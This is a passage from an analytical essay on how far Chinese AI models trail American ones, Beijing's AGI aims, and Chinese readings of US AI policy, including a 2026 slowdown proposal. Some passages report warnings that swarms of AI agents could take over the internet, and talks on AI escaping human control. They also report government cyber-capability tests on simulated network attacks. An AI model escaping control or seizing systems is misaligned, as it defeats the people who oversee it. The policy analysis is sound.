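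DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model that December. In a comparison by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, V3 came within two points of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. On Artificial Analysis's index, yaroslavvb found that V3 was 9.8 months behind. Both lags were far shorter than Schmidt's estimate of two or three years, but V3 attracted little notice outside the industry.

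DeepSeek then released R1 on 20 January 2025. By Raschka's method, it was 130 days behind, counting from the day OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1. DeepSeek had cut its lag by more than half in less than a month, though the exact improvement is uncertain because the two figures come from different versions of the index. Epoch AI judged that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

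A week after the release, investors panicked, and Nvidia, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

Part of the panic came from misreading DeepSeek's report that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. Many took this as the whole cost of matching OpenAI, but it left out salaries, earlier research and the purchase of the chips. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that month that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older and that its cost was roughly what one would expect from the falling price of AI. Amodei was also arguing for tighter chip controls, so he had an interest in how people understood DeepSeek's success, but the measurements of V3 support his figure for the lag.

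Americans had underestimated how fast a Chinese company could copy a new approach once somebody had proved that it worked, but this did not mean that China would soon catch up in everything. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. In CAISI's later tests, R1 scored 87.5% on one set of exam questions, almost as high as the 89.8% of GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months after R1. On a set of hacking challenges, R1 scored 17% and GPT-5 scored 74%. Someone who judged R1 by its exam results would therefore have thought it much closer to American models than someone who gave it long practical tasks.

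### Kimi K3, July 2026

By the spring of 2026 American leaders were again fairly comfortable. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), they relied on estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. CAISI's finding on V4 Pro fell within that range.

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, it was by far the largest open-weight model. It beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both less than six weeks old, in a test of building web pages. Axios declared that America's commanding lead was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him as putting the gap at "something approaching a matter of weeks". He was less certain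 when Chow (2026) interviewed him for *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, and said "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on".

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5, the strongest of the three, on 12. In the essay, scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to act as an agent, and that none covered cybersecurity, biology or very long documents.

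| Measure of Kimi K3 | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index, calculated by scaling01 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, calculated by Raschka at the release of the weights | 95 days |
| Epoch AI's index, calculated by scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Time for Moonshot to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, forecast by scaling01 | 8.6 months |

Fedasiuk's estimate of "weeks" matches the top row of the table, but the index in that row gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 was strong. Epoch AI's index uses item response theory and covers more mathematics. On Epoch's hardest mathematics test, K3 scored below a seven-month-old American model.

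A week after K3's release, the British and American institutes published a joint test of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Testers asked models to break into a simulated company network, an attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

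These tests were few, and the institutes called them preliminary. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, so they compared K3 with what those models could do rather than what the public could make them do. K3 was still dangerous, since it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) was right to check Moonshot's claim to match the best American models against the results.

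The earlier estimates therefore overstated the American lead, but by months rather than years. Lambert's estimate that the gap had shrunk from the usual six to nine months to between three and five has held up better than "weeks". Amodei's estimate in May of six to twelve months was for the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts it with K3's arrival, but K3's skill at building web pages did not refute that estimate.

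Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October suggested that July had not been a false alarm, even though K3 had dropped to ninth place by September. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. Moonshot had also risen faster than scaling01's forecast suggested. Scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview around 23 December, but two months before that date K3.1 Pro outscored the successor to Fable 5, a model that scaling01 had rated about equal to Mythos Preview. Scaling01 trusts Artificial Analysis's index less than Epoch's, and the forecast may yet prove right on Epoch's.

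### Copied outputs and models held back

Distillation could make China look stronger than it is, because a lag in months does not measure how much help the follower had in catching up. American companies say they have traced large distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories, but it is unclear how much these campaigns helped. The essay by scaling01 found that Chinese scores on Artificial Analysis's index had been rising faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, despite China's smaller supply of chips, and suggested distillation as one cause. It also offered innocent explanations, such as following being easier than leading. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was weak at cyberattacks. That would make sense if American companies' safeguards blocked the most dangerous answers, leaving less to copy.

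Lambert and Chan both doubt that distillation explains most of the progress. Lambert thinks it contributed relatively little to K3, and Chan points to original methods in Chinese research papers that American researchers recognise as real advances. Their evidence shows that Chinese laboratories are capable, but not how much of the progress came from distillation. A clean test would be whether the gap widened after American companies had blocked distillation.

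Unreleased American models have the same effect on the apparent gap, because the best public American models lag behind the best private ones. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and even then only selected organisations got access. Raschka and scaling01 warn that laboratories may reach a score in private well before any public model does. If American companies usually hold models back for two months longer than Chinese companies do, a measured lag of three months would actually be five. Chinese companies could also be holding models back, and American analysts are even less likely to know about those.

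### Military AI

None of these tests covers targeting, command systems or autonomous weapons. The hacking tests come closest, but they measure commercial models. A country can lead in chatbots and still be slow to put AI into its armed forces, which also need suitable sensors, data and trained people.

The public evidence on the Chinese army's use of AI consists largely of speeches, journal articles and purchasing records. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts that the army and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. Contracts show what the army wanted to buy but not whether it works, and the most sensitive purchases are presumably secret. American intelligence agencies may know much more, but outsiders cannot check claims that China is ahead or behind in military AI the way they can check claims about Kimi K3.

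### Who was wrong, and by how much

The table sets public estimates beside the nearest available measurement. It is not a random sample, since striking claims are the ones people remember.

| Date | Estimate | Nearest measurement | Error about China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017 | Schmidt: China level by 2020, ahead by 2025, dominant by 2030 | CAISI: best Chinese model still behind in late 2025 | Too high, by years |
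| Mar 2021 | National Security Commission on AI: China could overtake the US within a decade | None until 2031 | Unknown |
| Oct 2021 | Nicolas Chaillan, former Air Force software chief: the US has already lost | ChatGPT gave the US a clear lead a year later | Far too high |
| Late 2022 | Some experts, in Chow: US ahead by three years or more | SemiAnalysis: V3 matched GPT-4o 25 months after ChatGPT's release | Too low, by about a year or more |
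| May 2024 | Schmidt: US two or three years ahead | yaroslavvb: 9.8 months in December | Too low, probably by a year or more |
| Jan 2025 | Amodei: V3 close to US models 7–10 months older | yaroslavvb: 9.8 months | About right |
| Mar 2025 | US intelligence agencies: China has a strategy to displace the US as the most influential AI power by 2030 | None; the claim concerns aims | Unknown |
| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House AI adviser: three to six months | Epoch AI: about three months in October | About right |
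| Apr 2026 | Chan: several months or more | Two months on one index; eight from CAISI | About right, but vague |
| May 2026 | Amodei: 6–12 months in the most dangerous cyber capabilities | UK AISI: 4–7 months | Too low at the upper end |
| July 2026 | Fedasiuk: a matter of weeks | scaling01: 1.2–5.3 months | Too high on most measures, by up to four months |
| July 2026 | Lambert: three to five months | Raschka: 95 days | About right |
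| Sept 2026 | Samm Sacks, Johns Hopkins University, in ABC News: gap "narrow and fragile" | Raschka: three months in December; Epoch AI: 6–7 in cyber | About right, less so in cyber |

Between 2017 and 2021, the prominent mistaken estimates put China years ahead of its actual position. Schmidt gave his dates soon after Beijing published its plan to lead the world in AI, and he seems to have treated the plan's goals as a forecast. His predictions were hard to check at the time because few people were yet comparing general-purpose language models.

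From late 2022 to the end of 2024, many Americans underestimated China instead. ChatGPT and the new chip controls led them to think that China was years behind, but by the end of 2024 the gap was under a year. Schmidt made both errors, which is some evidence that neither came from a fixed prejudice about China. In December 2024, before R1 was released, he corrected himself and said that China had caught up remarkably in six months.

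Since R1, the errors in American estimates have mostly been a matter of months. Before K3, Americans who relied on the eight-month figure probably underrated China's general ability by three to five months. After K3, those who said China was only weeks behind overrated it by a similar amount on the broader measures, and by more on cyberattacks. The measurements differ by several months, so an estimate that is off by two or three may not be wrong.

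This record gives only limited support to the idea that the United States raced because it overestimated Chinese AI. The US government imposed its main chip controls in October 2022, when prominent Americans were starting to underestimate China. If misperception explains that decision, the government more likely misjudged China's intentions or the value of AI than the quality of Chinese AI.

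## Documents and spending as evidence of China's AI aims

Many Americans believe Beijing wants to build AGI before the United States does. Chinese policy texts and budgets can partly test that belief, while measurements of Chinese models cannot show what Beijing wants from them. The test works only if one distinguishes the party-state from the companies, because a founder who promises AGI to investors does not speak for Xi Jinping.

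### Three official texts

In its 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, set two deadlines before the 2030 goal. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025. The target for the core AI industry was 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The drafters called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted a first-mover advantage for China. They also admitted that the country lacked major original results in basic theory and high-end chips.

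China's 2017 plan is a plan to lead in AI, so American intelligence agencies had some basis for saying in 2025 that China meant to become the most influential AI power by 2030. But a country can try to lead an industry without trying to be first to AGI. Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the 2017 plan rarely mentions general AI systems.

In August 2025 the State Council (2025) published its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, which mostly concern adoption. The council wants the penetration rate of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it wants AI used in six fields, including science, industry and public administration. In a short passage on models, it calls for work on basic theory, varied designs and more efficient training, but does not mention AGI. In another passage, it calls for engineering breakthroughs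 in very large computing clusters.

The National People's Congress adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. One sentence in the plan encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

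The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI only briefly. Johanna Costigan points out in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the government's work report for 2026 left AGI out, so officials apparently thought it worth including in a five-year plan but not in a one-year plan. AI in general gets far more attention in the five-year plan, with 52 mentions by Martin Chorzempa's count in the same forum, compared with six in the previous one. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, finds that many of the passages repeat the AI+ opinions almost word for word.

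### What 通用人工智能 means

The Chinese term in question is 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". A translator therefore has to choose between "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "general-purpose AI", which could describe a more ordinary system, such as a chatbot that drafts letters and writes computer code.

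The choice began to matter in April 2023, when the Politburo, the party's 24-member leadership body, said that "importance should be attached" to developing 通用人工智能. The South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated this as AGI. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* explained the term a couple of months later by contrasting it with specialised AI, which suggests the modest meaning. But another state newspaper, the *Economic Daily*, defined it as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", as quoted by Heide.

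William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think the disputed Chinese term means the same thing as AGI. They told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, that the computer scientist Pei Wang proposed it for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised as AGI. Their team studied thousands of Chinese documents and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably and often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

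CSET's own translators disagree. Their note to *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), an interview with a leading Chinese AI scientist, says that Chinese writers usually use "general AI" to mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. Zhu's usage in the interview hardly fits that definition, because he requires general AI to handle an unlimited range of tasks, find tasks for itself and make decisions based on its own values.

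The best clue to the Five-Year Plan's meaning is its next sentence, which deals separately with "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型), as Qian observes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a 2026 ChinaTalk essay. The drafters used that term for chatbots, so AGI is the more likely reading of the earlier one, though Costigan still prefers "general-purpose AI". Even if Qian is right, translating the term as AGI makes the sentence more ambitious but not more urgent, because a government that "explores pathways" has not set a date or chosen a method.

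### Reasons to think Beijing is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers see current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The top leaders have not made AGI a national priority. They want to move the economy away from cheap exports and expect AI to help by spreading through ordinary businesses. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and concluded that the race to AGI is between American companies.

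In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between someone who believes China is in the AI race and a sceptic, which included figures on spending and computing power. The Bank of China had just promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan over five years, or about $28 billion a year, but that money was also meant for robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. Stargate, an American data-centre project, had planned spending of $100 billion a year. China's industry ministry funded work on 通用人工智能 (general AI) in the same round as the metaverse. The projects' target was data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

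The sceptic's best point is that the estimated one million AI chips China added in 2024 were spread over many small data centres, many of them underused. In theory, that was enough chips for several clusters of 100,000. Export controls can explain why China had too few chips, but not why nobody brought together the ones it had.

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan attributes China's emphasis on efficiency, adoption and physical products partly to a shortage of chips and money and partly to government policy. He also notes that when Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to favour China's own chip makers. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would probably have imported as many H200s as it could.

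China's regulation of AI also suggests that the government was not in a desperate hurry. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence before offering it to the public. However, the delay concerned the release of a product and need not have slowed the research.

### Reasons to think it is

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, argues that adopting AI and pursuing AGI support each other. In its account, putting AI into factories and public services brings in money and political support, while frontier research gives the party advanced AI that no foreign government can cut off. If so, official enthusiasm for adoption is poor evidence that China is not racing toward AGI. American companies also sell AI to offices while they pursue AGI.

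The foundation's strongest evidence predates ChatGPT. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. The city followed in 2023 with a plan to combine computing power from several providers and explore "new paths toward AGI". Heide reports that city officials called the need for computing power urgent and planned to draw on neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Anhui, Inner Mongolia and Shanghai later announced their own AGI competitions or programmes. Some local pooling of compute was therefore under way before the sceptics said there was none.

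The Jamestown Foundation is less convincing about the national texts. It treats the AI+ targets as a benchmark for "applied AGI". It also reads a 2018 speech by Xi as a blueprint that presupposed AGI, though it concedes that Xi did not use the term. By that standard, almost any serious AI policy would count as evidence of a race to AGI.

The language of the Five-Year Plan is competitive. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China promised "extraordinary measures" in the plan to lead in AI and other technologies, and Janes notes the plan's emphasis on AI for the armed forces. Americans are right that China is competing hard in AI, including military AI, but the claim about AGI needs more support than the plan's language provides.

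Hannas and Chang think sceptics may be looking for the wrong kind of project. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that China has a broader idea than the United States of how to reach AGI, and that robots, drones and other machines that learn from the physical world are an important part of it. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes similar work at leading state-funded institutes. If Hannas and Chang are right, the absence of enormous clusters shows only that China isn't copying the American method. China's spending on these other routes is hard to establish (The Washington Times, 2025).

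Qian describes the same idea as a loop in which an AI system perceives its surroundings, predicts what an action will do, acts through a robot and learns from the result. This route suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips, and Qian thinks both necessity and conviction contributed to its popularity. The route would also be slow. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that AGI is close.

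The evidence about the leadership's interest in AGI is so thin that people read it in opposite ways. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI. Qian presents this as the most direct example of AGI thinking reaching the leadership, because Zheng has his own theory of AGI. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the meeting saw Zheng as an old-school computer vision specialist and took his selection as a sign that the leaders were not especially interested in AGI. The official summary mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence. In CSET's translation, it quoted Xi on the need to "win superiority in the field of AI", but AEI's *China's AI Strategy* points out that the state broadcaster's headline stressed applications.

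### What the companies want

Several Chinese founders say they want AGI. ChinaTalk quotes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as saying "Our destination is AGI", and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. In September 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu described AGI as a certainty and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Others are doubtful, including Baidu's Robin Li, who said that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

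In September 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) judged Chinese laboratories to be as focused on superintelligence as their American rivals. Alvin Wang Graylin had left a Shanghai conference that July with the impression that they were less focused on it. He writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that the laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

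The two accounts differ on priorities more than on the goal. A machine that could do most human work would meet the usual American definition of AGI, even if its makers described it in practical terms. Wu himself argues for AGI on commercial grounds, reasoning that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so AGI would create the largest industry on earth.

Companies can also get closer to AGI without announcing it. Qian cites the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory whose system reportedly discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers consider purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its new code. Many American researchers expect this kind of automation to lead to AGI, but Chinese companies have good reasons to pursue it even if they don't expect that result.

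### Weighing the evidence

A published plan is good evidence of what Beijing wants its bureaucracy to do, because officials cannot carry out an aim they haven't been told about. But it cannot rule out a secret programme like the Soviet Union's Biopreparat. A plan can also be out of date. The Five-Year Plan appeared just before a run of strong Chinese models that began in April 2026. By September Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, was saying that models should not be allowed to improve themselves continuously without human involvement. That suggests at least some official advisers now take self-improving models seriously.

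Local AGI programmes are weaker evidence of China's aims. Graylin reports that Beijing assesses regional leaders on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability. An official who wants credit for innovation has a reason to label a project as AGI even if he would have funded it anyway.

Company statements may be marketing. Z.ai's chief executive gave his account of AGI in an interview shortly before the company sold shares to the public. But American executives have similar incentives, so anyone who takes their promises seriously can't dismiss the Chinese ones for that reason alone. Large training runs and automated research are more persuasive evidence in both countries, because companies have to spend money on them.

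Companies' ambitions would reveal more about the state's aims if companies and the state were merging, and there are some signs that they are. Graylin says DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model and is valued partly on the expectation of state support. He also says that central and local governments want shares in start-ups, but that firms with plans to expand abroad often resist because foreign customers distrust state ownership. Their resistance suggests that these firms are not already arms of the government.

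Low spending is weak evidence about China's aims, because a country short of chips would spend less than the United States whether or not it wanted to race. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing wants to race for AGI, and that low spending is 80% likely if it does and 95% likely if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, low spending lowers the observer's estimate only from 30% to 27%. Scattered chips are stronger evidence, because a racing government would try to gather them. If scattering is 30% likely when Beijing wants to race and 90% likely when it doesn't, it lowers the estimate from 30% to about 13%. These figures are invented, but they show why the sceptics should rely more on how China uses its chips than on how much it spends.

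That argument has weakened since early 2025. In DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan, Kendra Schaefer explains that Beijing is building a national network to pool computing power and send work to idle data centres. She sees it as an attempt to get more out of existing hardware after local governments built data centres with little regard for demand. Sending many customers' jobs to spare machines is different from building the single, tightly connected cluster that a very large training run normally needs, and the plan includes only feasibility studies for clusters on that scale. Counting chips inside China also misses part of the effort. Graylin found that the best Chinese models still depend largely on advanced Nvidia hardware that companies use through partners abroad.

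The evidence is consistent with the Chinese government wanting to lead in AI and keeping AGI open as a possibility, while several Chinese companies try to build it. Americans who think the Chinese state has staked its future on reaching superintelligence first are probably mistaken about its intentions, though it would also be wrong to think that nobody in China is trying. Any agreement on restraint would require Beijing to hold back these companies, even if it has no AGI project of its own to give up.

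### What would show a change

ChinaTalk would reconsider if the government or major investors began radically centralising resources and also changed how they talked in public. Several more specific developments would also suggest that Beijing had started to race, though each could have another explanation.

| Development | Position in 2026 | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing builds a very large cluster and reserves it for one or two laboratories | The Five-Year Plan asks for feasibility studies | The laboratories may need it to serve customers |
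| The annual work report sets a date for AGI | The 2026 report does not mention AGI | Officials may adopt a slogan without funding it |
| Beijing keeps the best Chinese models at home | Press reports in July said it was considering export limits; laboratory heads told Graylin they felt no pressure to close their models | Beijing may want to stop misuse or gain a bargaining chip |
| The party sets up a leading group on AI, perhaps under Xi | An academic at Renmin University thinks it may be ready to | The group may exist to manage safety or talks with Washington |
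| Beijing lets leading laboratories import all the foreign chips they can buy | Chan reports limits on the H200 | Chinese chip makers may have fallen behind schedule |

How Beijing used chips once Chinese chipmakers could meet demand would be a better test of its aims than any of these. At present, it could want to race but lack the chips. If it had enough and still spread them among hospitals, factories and city governments, a shortage would no longer explain its choices, and the case that it isn't racing would be much stronger.

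## How Chinese officials and experts read American AI policy

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 alarmed China, according to Zeng (2025) in *ChatGPT as a security threat*. The chatbot made China appear to be losing ground in technology, and it threatened the Communist Party's control over ideas. Beijing regulated generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) to protect stability at home while working to improve Chinese models. In Zeng's account, DeepSeek's success then made Americans feel insecure, and the race intensified.

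*被重塑的世界* ("A reshaped world"), an article by scholars at Huaqiao University, describes the ideological worry. It argues that whoever sets a chatbot's algorithms can influence its answers and so gains power over public debate, and it considers this influence subtler than anything in earlier contests between great powers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has translated the article.

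The Chinese Communist Party's concern for regime security makes the security dilemma harder to escape. A chatbot that will discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre weakens Chinese censorship even if its makers weren't thinking about China. Even if Washington promised restraint in military AI, the party would still have reason to fear American software.

The government also benefits from official alarm about American AI. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. A minister who warns about American AI may therefore be afraid of it, want provincial officials to work harder, or both.

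### Military writers on the American lead

Zeng's study *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 whose titles contain the words for "intelligent" and "military". The writers were mainly officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, which was named more often than all other countries combined. The writers admired American military AI and discussed catching up with it more than overtaking it.

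In 2021, the former Air Force software chief Nicolas Chaillan announced that the United States had already lost to China in AI. That same year, three Chinese authors described AI in their own army's training as "relatively weak". Later tests of commercial models suggest that the Chinese authors had the better idea of who was ahead, though no public test covers military AI.

Their modesty may have been partly self-interested, because an engineer who wants money for military AI has a reason to say China is behind. Almost all the articles called for urgent action, but Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that adopting AI hastily could bring the army "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

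Two events created much of the Chinese anxiety about falling behind in AI. In late 2014 Chuck Hagel, then US defense secretary, introduced the "Third Offset" strategy, which Chinese strategists understood as a plan to use AI and other technology to stay ahead of China and Russia. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Se-dol. Hu Xiaofeng, of the Chinese army's National Defence University, wrote that year that an army could catch up gradually in machinery and information technology but perhaps not in AI, because a war might come first. "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up," he wrote. In 2024 Aschenbrenner made much the same argument to Americans.

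The White House published two reports on AI in October 2016, and many Chinese strategists saw them as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. China's own 2017 plan resembled them closely, so some of what alarmed Americans in that plan came from the American reports. The strategists probably read too much into the reports, since President Obama had three months left in office and Donald Trump did not issue an executive order on AI leadership until February 2019.

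### The Geneva talks

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss AI that escapes human control, and the Chinese complained about export controls. ChinaTechNews adds that the Americans preferred technical questions and the Chinese broader ones. Seth Center, who led the American team, later said that China's "scripted" diplomacy did not suit such a new and changing subject. The Americans were also unsure whom to negotiate with, because several Chinese agencies oversee AI.

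Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes the Geneva meeting more favorably. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he calls it a cautious but meaningful step and does not mention the quarrel over chips. He links the meeting to Xi and President Biden's agreement that November to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

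Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser during the talks, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Beijing sees proposed limits on AI as a trap. He is an American describing Chinese beliefs, but ChinaTechNews reports the same suspicion, that talk of safety is a pretext for preserving the American lead. It also reports that China has long avoided bilateral negotiations in fields where it thinks it is behind.

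An adviser to the Chinese government said in September 2026 that Beijing might no longer feel the need to link AI talks to chip supplies, because Chinese laboratories had released so many impressive models since April. If the adviser is right, Chinese progress could make an agreement easier to reach, whereas Americans who want to negotiate from a commanding lead would expect it to make one harder.

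### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

Relations over AI were already poor that month. On 8 September American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, and China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless. Two days later Anthropic said some Chinese laboratories had routed their users to its Claude model to collect the exchanges as training data. The company also said users from China's armed forces and defence companies had entered weapons plans into Claude.

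On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also said that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation.

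In the same essay he wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against distillation, chip smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with his call to slow down.

Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. On 14 September he called the efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America, according to the Associated Press article *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026).

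In a brief answer to a question about Amodei's essay, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, presented his words as a response to calls for a slowdown and did not mention that Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on China. A reader could easily conclude that Beijing objected to slowing down, when Guo may have been objecting to what Amodei said about China.

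The state-run newspaper *Global Times* went further than Guo, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of measures to contain China, in an editorial. In a later article, the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua told the newspaper that no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to stop while it continued. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reprinted that article. *Global Times* is useful evidence of what Chinese readers hear about America, but its editorials do not commit the government as a spokesman's answer does.

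A reasonable argument supports the suspicion. If China is three months behind and both countries halve their pace, China will need six months to reach today's American level, twice as long as before. If both countries instead agreed not to go beyond today's best American model, China could catch up in three months. Amodei proposed a slower pace and also wanted to cut China's access to computing power, which Beijing could see as a request to accept second place.

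But a sincere American could have made the same proposal, since anyone who fears both runaway AI and a Chinese lead would hesitate to slow American companies without also slowing Chinese ones. The essay is therefore poor evidence of whether Amodei was using safety as an excuse. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, raised the practical problem of what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's computing power.

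### Chen Yixin's warning

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay on AI threats on 13 September, the day after Amodei's. It is unlikely to have been a reply, because a minister's article in an official journal probably takes more than a day to prepare. Chen runs China's intelligence service and secret police, so his views matter more than a newspaper's. His ministry also stands to gain when threats are taken seriously, much as the US Air Force did from fear of Soviet missiles.

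Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen listed six main risks and put political security first. He feared that hostile forces would use AI to produce rumours and harmful information cheaply and in bulk. His other concerns included espionage, foreign technology controls and AI's effect on military operations. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not allege that anyone had used them against China, and he did not mention China's own hacking.

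Chen's essay is as competitive as many American documents. Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and wants China to keep the initiative in both developing and governing it (English translation by Cowhig, in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026).

Small differences in English versions can change how threatening Chen sounds. Martin quotes him as saying that some countries and organisations "possess the capability" to find software flaws quickly and carry out complex attacks. ChinaTechNews's paraphrase, that certain countries could now use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons, sounds much more like an accusation.

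Chinese officials also share some of Amodei's fear of runaway AI. The day after Chen's essay appeared, China's internet regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, which treats loss of control as a core risk. So Beijing's hostility to Amodei's proposal doesn't mean it dismisses the danger he described.

### Scholars who want limited cooperation

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, offers a less accusing account of the rivalry, one that does not require either government to be plotting against the other. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) compares the rivalry point by point with Herz's security dilemma. The parallels include the lack of a binding treaty on AI and each country's doubts about the other's intentions. She accepts that Chinese policies such as the "Made in China 2025" industrial plan made Washington more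 cautious. American export controls then looked to China like an attempt to contain it.

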